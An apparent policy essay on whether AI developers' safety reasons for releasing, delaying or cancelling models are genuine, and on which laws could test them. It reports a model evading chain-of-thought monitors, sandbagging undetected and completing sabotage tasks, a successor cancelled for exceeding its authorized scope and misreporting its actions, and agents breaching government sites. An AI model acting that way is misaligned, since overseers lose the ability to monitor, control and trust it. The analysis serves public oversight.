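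OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a finding the company might have preferred to leave out, that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra had more control over that reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. Outside reviewers also found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its models. Transformer reports that one was the risk that a misaligned model could distort the monitoring tests.

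OpenAI answered that the main protection is a model that isn't inclined to misbehave, with monitoring as a second layer. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior as its predecessor. But the UK institute's results cast doubt on the main protection, and OpenAI's own results cast doubt on monitoring. The two layers also depend on each other, since a model that hides its reasoning well may look better behaved than it is.

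None of this shows that OpenAI's reason for the release was a pretext. The company had spent weeks and a good deal of computing power on safeguards it could have skipped, and it published evidence against itself. It most plausibly believed that Astra was safe enough. We can't tell from the record whether it would have believed this on September 1 if Anthropic had not been ahead. Minutes of the release decision would help, especially if they showed what the safety team had asked for and whether anyone had proposed a later date.

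### Why a real danger doesn't prove good safeguards

On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave strong outside support for the Critical rating. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. It has stronger security than the network Mythos Preview took over in April, and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

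Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the result's limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

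An outside assessment by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, was less alarming. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. Hardened targets are central to OpenAI's definition, so on this evidence alone Astra might not be Critical. Astra also scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, 52% against 51%. But the experts' attacks on a hardened browser and operating system support the first condition in the definition, and the Zero Energy runs support the second. Overall, the evidence favors OpenAI's rating, and if the rating was wrong, it was probably too cautious.

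Critics who thought OpenAI was exaggerating Astra's abilities in August therefore had a weak case. But the December result doesn't show that the company was right to release the model in September. The institute disabled the safeguards before testing, so it measured how much harm they must prevent, not whether they prevent it.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | What was switched off or missing |
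|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing jailbreaks (OpenAI) | 91.5% | 59% | The figure covers refusals only, not the other layers |
| Attacking security systems during a hacking task (OpenAI) | 0% | 56% | Safeguards observed but did not block |
| Attacking outside software projects (AI Security Institute) | 29.2% | 6.3% | Classifiers off |
| Breaking into Zero Energy (AI Security Institute) | 11 of 11 completed runs | None | Safeguards off, no defenders |

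None of these tests measured how the full set of safeguards holds up against a determined attacker. OpenAI described attempts by its own staff and outsiders to break the safeguards, and the results of those attempts would be the most relevant for judging the release.

A confirmed danger makes the September claim harder to defend, because a more capable model needs better protection. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of jailbreak requests and Astra failed to refuse 8.5%, nearly five times fewer. But the risk from jailbreaks would still have risen if an attacker who got past Astra's refusals could do more than five times as much damage as one who got past Sol's. Nobody has measured that ratio, but Astra broke into Zero Energy every time and Sol never did.

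### The successor that OpenAI dropped

On September 28, the day the UK institute published its findings about simulated attacks, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected to launch the model in October, and that it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. OpenAI's annual developer event, DevDay, was scheduled for September 29.

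Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). In a statement quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), she also described a trade-off between keeping an agent from exceeding its instructions and keeping it from giving up at the first obstacle, which she called "laziness".

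OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 but kept GPT-6 Astra on sale, although the UK institute had found that Astra attacked outsiders more often than its predecessor did. If doing worse than the previous model is a reason to cancel, that finding was a reason to cancel Astra too. OpenAI probably relied on its own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 behaved worse than GPT-6. Its decisions were therefore consistent, but only because it gave its own tests more weight than the institute's.

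Safety and product quality are hard to separate here. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions might harm the public, but it would also anger the businesses that paid for it. OpenAI could have canceled GPT-6.1 for either reason. Mixed motives don't make the safety reason false, since both concerns arise from the same test results. Evidence that customers had liked the model in early trials would show that safety made the difference.

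### Was it all for publicity?

Jackson thought that OpenAI had made the right decision but that governments should be the ones making it, and expected people to say that the company had cancelled the model to excite investors and the public. That theory, familiar from GPT-2, fits the August delay better than the September cancellation, because warning that a model may be able to break into almost anything also advertises its abilities, while saying that it deceives people and ignores its instructions is closer to admitting that the product is defective.

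The cancellation also had visible downsides for OpenAI. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic, and OpenAI went into DevDay without its most impressive new product. Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems and thought OpenAI must have noticed this before the announcement. If so, the announcement would have been a poor publicity stunt to aim at investors.

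A more plausible version of the theory is that OpenAI wanted to look responsible. According to Kobie, the company had recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and several American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. A cancellation would give reporters a better story. This motive would help explain why OpenAI talked about its decision, but it is a weaker explanation for the decision itself, since the company could have promised reforms and released the model anyway.

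David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. His departure is a reason not to take OpenAI's safety claims on trust, because he knew the work and gave up his job. It is weaker evidence about the decision to cancel GPT-6.1, which he may have welcomed. A company that fears losing such employees has another reason to cancel a badly behaved model. That reason is partly self-interested, but it exists only because employees believe the danger is real.

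How much OpenAI sacrificed by cancelling GPT-6.1 depends on what came next. It had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, so it had other new products. It planned to keep GPT-6.1's base model, the version before the later stages of training, and correct the failings in future versions. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by late November. If it was built on the same base, OpenAI gave up perhaps a month or two of sales, which is still a lot of money for a leading developer but much less than the loss of an entire model.

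GPT-6.2 also provides a way to check the stated reason for canceling GPT-6.1. Jain named two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 had done badly. If GPT-6.2 did clearly better on both, OpenAI applied the standard it had announced. If GPT-6.2 did no better, OpenAI either abandoned that standard within two months or had some other reason for canceling GPT-6.1.

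## Who could make an AI company prove its reason

OpenAI could clear up much of the doubt about GPT-6.1 Astra by publishing both that model's and GPT-6.2's scores on the two evaluations Jain named, but it would be hard to make the company do so. A legal test for pretext applies only where acting on the hidden motive would breach a duty, and a company is normally free not to sell a model, whatever its reason.

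### The missing duty

WTO members have promised not to use health rules to protect their farmers. Employers may not reject people because of their race, and federal agencies must give the public a genuine explanation. A judge who finds a pretext in one of these cases has found a violation or come close to finding one.

If internal emails proved that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview only to save computing power, the company would have misled the public. But a critic who proved this might still have no legal claim, because saving computing power is lawful and nobody outside the company had a right to buy the model.

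Two kinds of law get around this. Some prohibit false statements, so the lie is a violation even if the motive behind it is lawful. Others protect people affected by the decision, such as the rivals of a dominant company.

Releasing a model creates more duties than withholding one, because people harmed by the model may sue. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. In a negligence case, messages showing that executives privately doubted their safeguards could be very damaging. Withholding a model carries no real comparable legal risk. If Anthropic refused a hospital's request for Mythos Preview and criminals then hacked the hospital, the hospital could hardly sue Anthropic over the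 refusal.

The main laws that might help are these:

| Law | Who can act | What the company must disclose | Does motive matter? | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | State attorney general | Safety framework, reasons for changing it, risk summaries at release | Good faith is half of a defense | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act, from 2027** | State attorney general | Much the same | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
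| **Illinois SB 315** | State attorney general | Much the same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **EU AI Act** | European Commission | Technical documents, and further information on request | Hardly | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Consumer-deception law** | Federal Trade Commission, states, sometimes customers | Nothing until someone investigates or sues | Usually not | Court orders, sometimes refunds or fines |
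| **Securities law** | Securities and Exchange Commission, investors | Important facts about the business, once shares are public | Often | Damages and fines |
| **Antitrust law** | Governments, rivals, customers | Nothing until someone investigates or sues | Sometimes | Court orders, fines, triple damages in American private suits |

Antitrust law can examine a refusal most closely, as Apple discovered, but usually only if the company has market power.

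### California's rule on false statements

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer operations, and the law would not cover it.

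A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These rules give some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but only while the promises stay in the framework. A company that drops a promise and explains why has met the requirement, even if the explanation is weak.

When the developer deploys a model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Anthropic therefore probably deployed Mythos Preview when it let about 50 organizations use the model to repair their software. OpenAI would not have needed to publish a report on GPT-6.1, which it never released. The report must list general restrictions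 on the model's use, but the developer does not have to explain them.

The law still applies in part to a withheld model. A large developer that uses such a model internally must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the state may hold useful evidence that outsiders can't see about a model like Anthropic's Model 2.

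The provision closest to a pretext test prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, or about how it manages that risk. The prohibition does not apply if the statement was made in good faith, meaning sincerely, and was reasonable under the circumstances, which depends largely on how well it was supported.

The hypothetical directors from the first section show how this might work. The directors who wanted headlines announced a danger that nobody had looked for, and would face liability if the claim was false. Those who feared poisons without any supporting test acted in good faith, but might still be liable if their claim was both false and unreasonable. The directors who lacked computers are the hardest case, because the hacking risk they announced turned out to be real. A prosecutor could argue that they made a false statement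 about how they *managed* the risk when they claimed to be withholding the model because of it. That is a plausible reading of the text, but a court might not accept it.

The rule is also limited by its definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra might break into hardened systems by itself fits this definition fairly well. A claim that a model would help human hackers may not, so a company could exaggerate that danger without breaking SB 53.

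Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for good-faith, reasonable statements, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At its sales rate in June 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eleven minutes. A finding that it had lied would probably hurt it much more than the fine.

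### New York's reports and Illinois's auditors

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's rule on false statements almost word for word. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to receive reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

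Illinois went further with a law signed in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The company still chooses and pays the auditor.

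The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Two parts of the job bear directly on pretext:

- A developer's framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments as part of a decision to deploy a model. An auditor could check whether that review took place, and whether it came before the decision.
- The auditor must report material departures from the law's requirements and explain the rationale for each. Those requirements include the rule on false statements, so an auditor who found that a company had lied about a catastrophic risk should report it.

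However, the audits are much better suited to finding too little caution than caution used as a pretext. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its own policy did not require it to. A company that is stricter than its framework requires still follows it, so an auditor would have no obvious reason to ask for its rationale. A yearly audit may also come too late, after a newer model has replaced the one in question.

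Private citizens can't enforce these laws directly. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits. California doesn't expressly rule them out, but there too only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. An attorney general with limited staff will probably pursue companies that hid a danger before companies that may have exaggerated one.

### Europe's stronger powers

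The EU AI Act requires developers of advanced models to publish training-data summaries and other documentation, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. The Act adds security and reporting duties for models that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, by demanding information, testing models itself and restricting their sale.

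The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It could ask a developer why it considered its safeguards adequate and check the answer against internal documents. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

These powers let the Commission test whether evidence supports a decision to release a model. They are much less useful when a company withholds one. The main duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so the Commission has little reason to ask why a company kept one off it.

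### Customers and investors

Consumer-deception law applies to what a company tells its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something relevant to their choices, without proving that the company meant to deceive. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. This resembles the rule that stops federal agencies from adding reasons later. If a company advertised its model's safeguards as effective and tested them only afterwards, good results would not fully excuse it.

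A false reason for withholding a model is harder to fit into this law, since customers can't buy the model. The FTC would have to argue that the claim helped sell something else, perhaps by making the company's other models look more advanced. Duball points out that President Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI.

Securities law fits the suspected motives better. Suppose a company tells investors that it delayed a model because of hacking risks, when the real obstacle was a shortage of chips. The difference would matter to an investor, though not to most users, because a shortage may limit sales for years. Some securities law already covers private share sales, and stricter rules apply to a public offering.

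In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main antifraud rule on false statements, but that a half-truth can. This distinction matters when a company has more than one reason for delaying a model. The company may avoid liability if it gives no reason, but may be liable if it cites only the risk of hacking when a shortage of chips would have caused the same delay.

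The Supreme Court also addressed insincere reasons in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991). A bank's directors had urged minority shareholders to accept a merger because the price was high, and a jury found that the directors did not believe this. The Court held that directors can be liable for misstating their reasons, but only if the statement also misleads people about its subject, which in that case was the value of the shares. Under this approach, the directors who lacked computers could defend themselves by proving that the hacking risk was real, although investors might reply that the directors had hidden the shortage.

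A company may also be liable under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) if a statement of belief in its share prospectus is misleading because it leaves out important facts about the basis for that belief. For example, investors could have a good claim if the company wrote that it believed its safeguards were sufficient but did not mention that its own safety team disagreed.

Investors who allege fraud, though, must describe facts that strongly suggest intent, usually before they can demand internal documents. That suggestion must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. For Mythos Preview, the public evidence favors a genuine fear of hacking, so a claim that Anthropic invented that fear would probably fail at this stage. A claim that it hid a second reason would be stronger.

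### The voluntary federal review

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government assess certain models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order doesn't let the government approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

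Under the review described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating companies are then asked to give the government those models before giving them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

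This gives the government independent evidence of whether a model is dangerous, which would help with a support test. But the public can't use that evidence unless it is published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the testing framework it finalized in August. A company could truthfully say it had taken part in the review without disclosing the result.

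In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment with the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced way to enforce it. On December 3, the White House published deadlines for the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. It has until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for those controls in place, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then.

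Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will presumably apply. Still, these public promises may gain some legal force. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive, and could apply the same theory to a company that advertised an audit it never arranged.

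### Outside assessors or government decisions

The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while cleared agencies make the final decision. These centers do not depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities. The plan would make findings of danger more reliable, but the assessors would not ask why a company acted on them.

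Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* raised the concern that a planned federal working group reportedly included only government and industry. Independent researchers would have less reason to protect either side. Companies could also be required to report more often. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), an earlier bill, would have required a public risk assessment at least every 90 days and a yearly audit. Quarterly reports would match the pace of releases much better than audits alone.

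Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. He argues that even if OpenAI behaves responsibly, its competitors may take advantage of any delay. He also doubts OpenAI's candor, because it apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

His proposal would supply much of the missing duty. If a federal agency denied permission for a release, it would normally have to give its reasons at the time, and a court could reject a contrived one, as the Supreme Court did with the census question. But the government would then be the one suspected of pretext. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic while negotiating with it, is now a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed the deadlines with Anthropic and the other companies. A licensing system would need an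 agency independent of the government's own AI contracts.

SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois law and the proposals by Jackson and the Federation do not apply the tests from trade or discrimination law to a company's reason for a release decision. SB 53 does, however, shift the burden of proof to the developer in whistleblower cases. An employee who works on critical risks must first show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The *Mt. Healthy* rule is less strict, requiring an employer to show only that it more likely than not would have done the same.

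A legislature could write a similar rule for release decisions. It might require a large developer to file a short statement whenever it withholds, restricts or releases a model above some danger threshold. The statement would give the main reasons for the decision, the test results the decision-makers had read and the alternatives they had rejected. The company would have to tell the truth, but it could still withhold a model for commercial reasons if it said so.

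### Objections to such a duty

Companies could fairly object that publishing evidence of danger may itself be dangerous. Existing laws partly address this. All three states let a company redact published documents for public safety, but the company must describe the redaction as far as is safe and keep the original for five years. In Illinois, a company can make auditors read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

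Secrecy would remain a problem when the public has to trust the reviewer. If a confidential auditor reports only that a company's reasons were genuine, a skeptic must decide whether the auditor was competent and independent. That is still better than having only the company's word.

Scrutiny may also lead companies to say less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that the false-statement rule is "an incentive for AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk". This is a serious drawback, because even an uncertain warning is useful. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the danger, but a cautious lawyer may still advise silence. A duty to file a reason would work better here than a rule that only punishes false ones, because silence would no longer be the safe choice.

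A company that must give reasons can write a careful memorandum for the file that bears little relation to the real discussion, and some would. But a false memorandum has to agree with emails, budgets and launch plans written by people who did not know about the pretense, and it can't easily change those records. Duball, for example, cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

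Courts are too slow to keep up with releases, and no trial could have finished in the nine weeks before Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on sale. But a filing requirement doesn't depend on a trial, because the company must put its explanation on record the day it makes the decision. An investigator can test that explanation a year later, and her finding would still help people judge the company's next claim.

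Trump has said that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. He is right about the support test, because a judge would need experts to determine whether a score on a hacking test justified a restriction. Judging sincerity takes much less technical knowledge. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not have to understand payment software to see that Apple's study was written after Apple had chosen its fee.

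The hardest objection to answer is that suspicion discourages sincere caution. If withholding a model leads to an investigation and selling it does not, a nervous executive has one more reason to sell. To reduce this effect, the duty should also apply to releases, so that a company can't avoid it by being less careful, and it should protect honest mistakes, as many employment courts do. Even then, an honest company would spend time and money answering questions, so an investigator should need some specific sign of pretext before demanding its internal messages.

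### Who should bear the burden of proof?

A legislature could place the burden of persuasion in three ways:

| Who must persuade | Result when the evidence is even | Error that becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| **A company that withholds a model** | The reviewer rejects its claim of danger | Rejecting a genuine fear |
| **A company that releases a model** | The reviewer rejects its claim that the safeguards are adequate | Keeping a safe model from the public |
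| **The challenger** | The company's reason stands | Believing a false reason, whether for withholding or releasing |

Existing law mostly puts the burden of proof on the challenger. A state attorney general must prove that a statement was false, and an investor must prove fraud. This protects honest companies, but also dishonest ones that keep good control of their documents.

The right choice depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose, as an invented example, that punishing a company for a genuine fear does five times as much harm as believing a pretext, because it makes other companies stay quiet about real dangers. A reviewer should then call the reason a pretext only if she is more than about 83% sure. This suggests that the challenger should bear a heavy burden of proof.

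If wrongly allowing a release does five times as much harm as wrongly delaying one, she should stop the release if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the safeguards are inadequate. The company would therefore have to make her at least 83% confident that they are adequate. The same ratio supports opposite rules for withholding and releasing.

The ratio will vary by model. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can copy them and the company can't recall them. That company should have to prove more than one that runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off. Delay can also do harm, as when defenders need a model to find flaws before attackers do, and that harm would lower the standard.

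The burden of production is easier to assign. The company holds the records, so it should always have to state its reason and produce the basic evidence for it.

A restriction that falls mainly on competitors, like Anthropic's hidden limit on people using Claude Fable 5 to build advanced AI, deserves a different rule. If the company cites safety, it is reasonable to make it prove that the danger was its reason. Such a company has more to gain from a pretext than one that keeps a model from everyone, and wrongly ruling against it would do less to discourage warnings about danger to the public.
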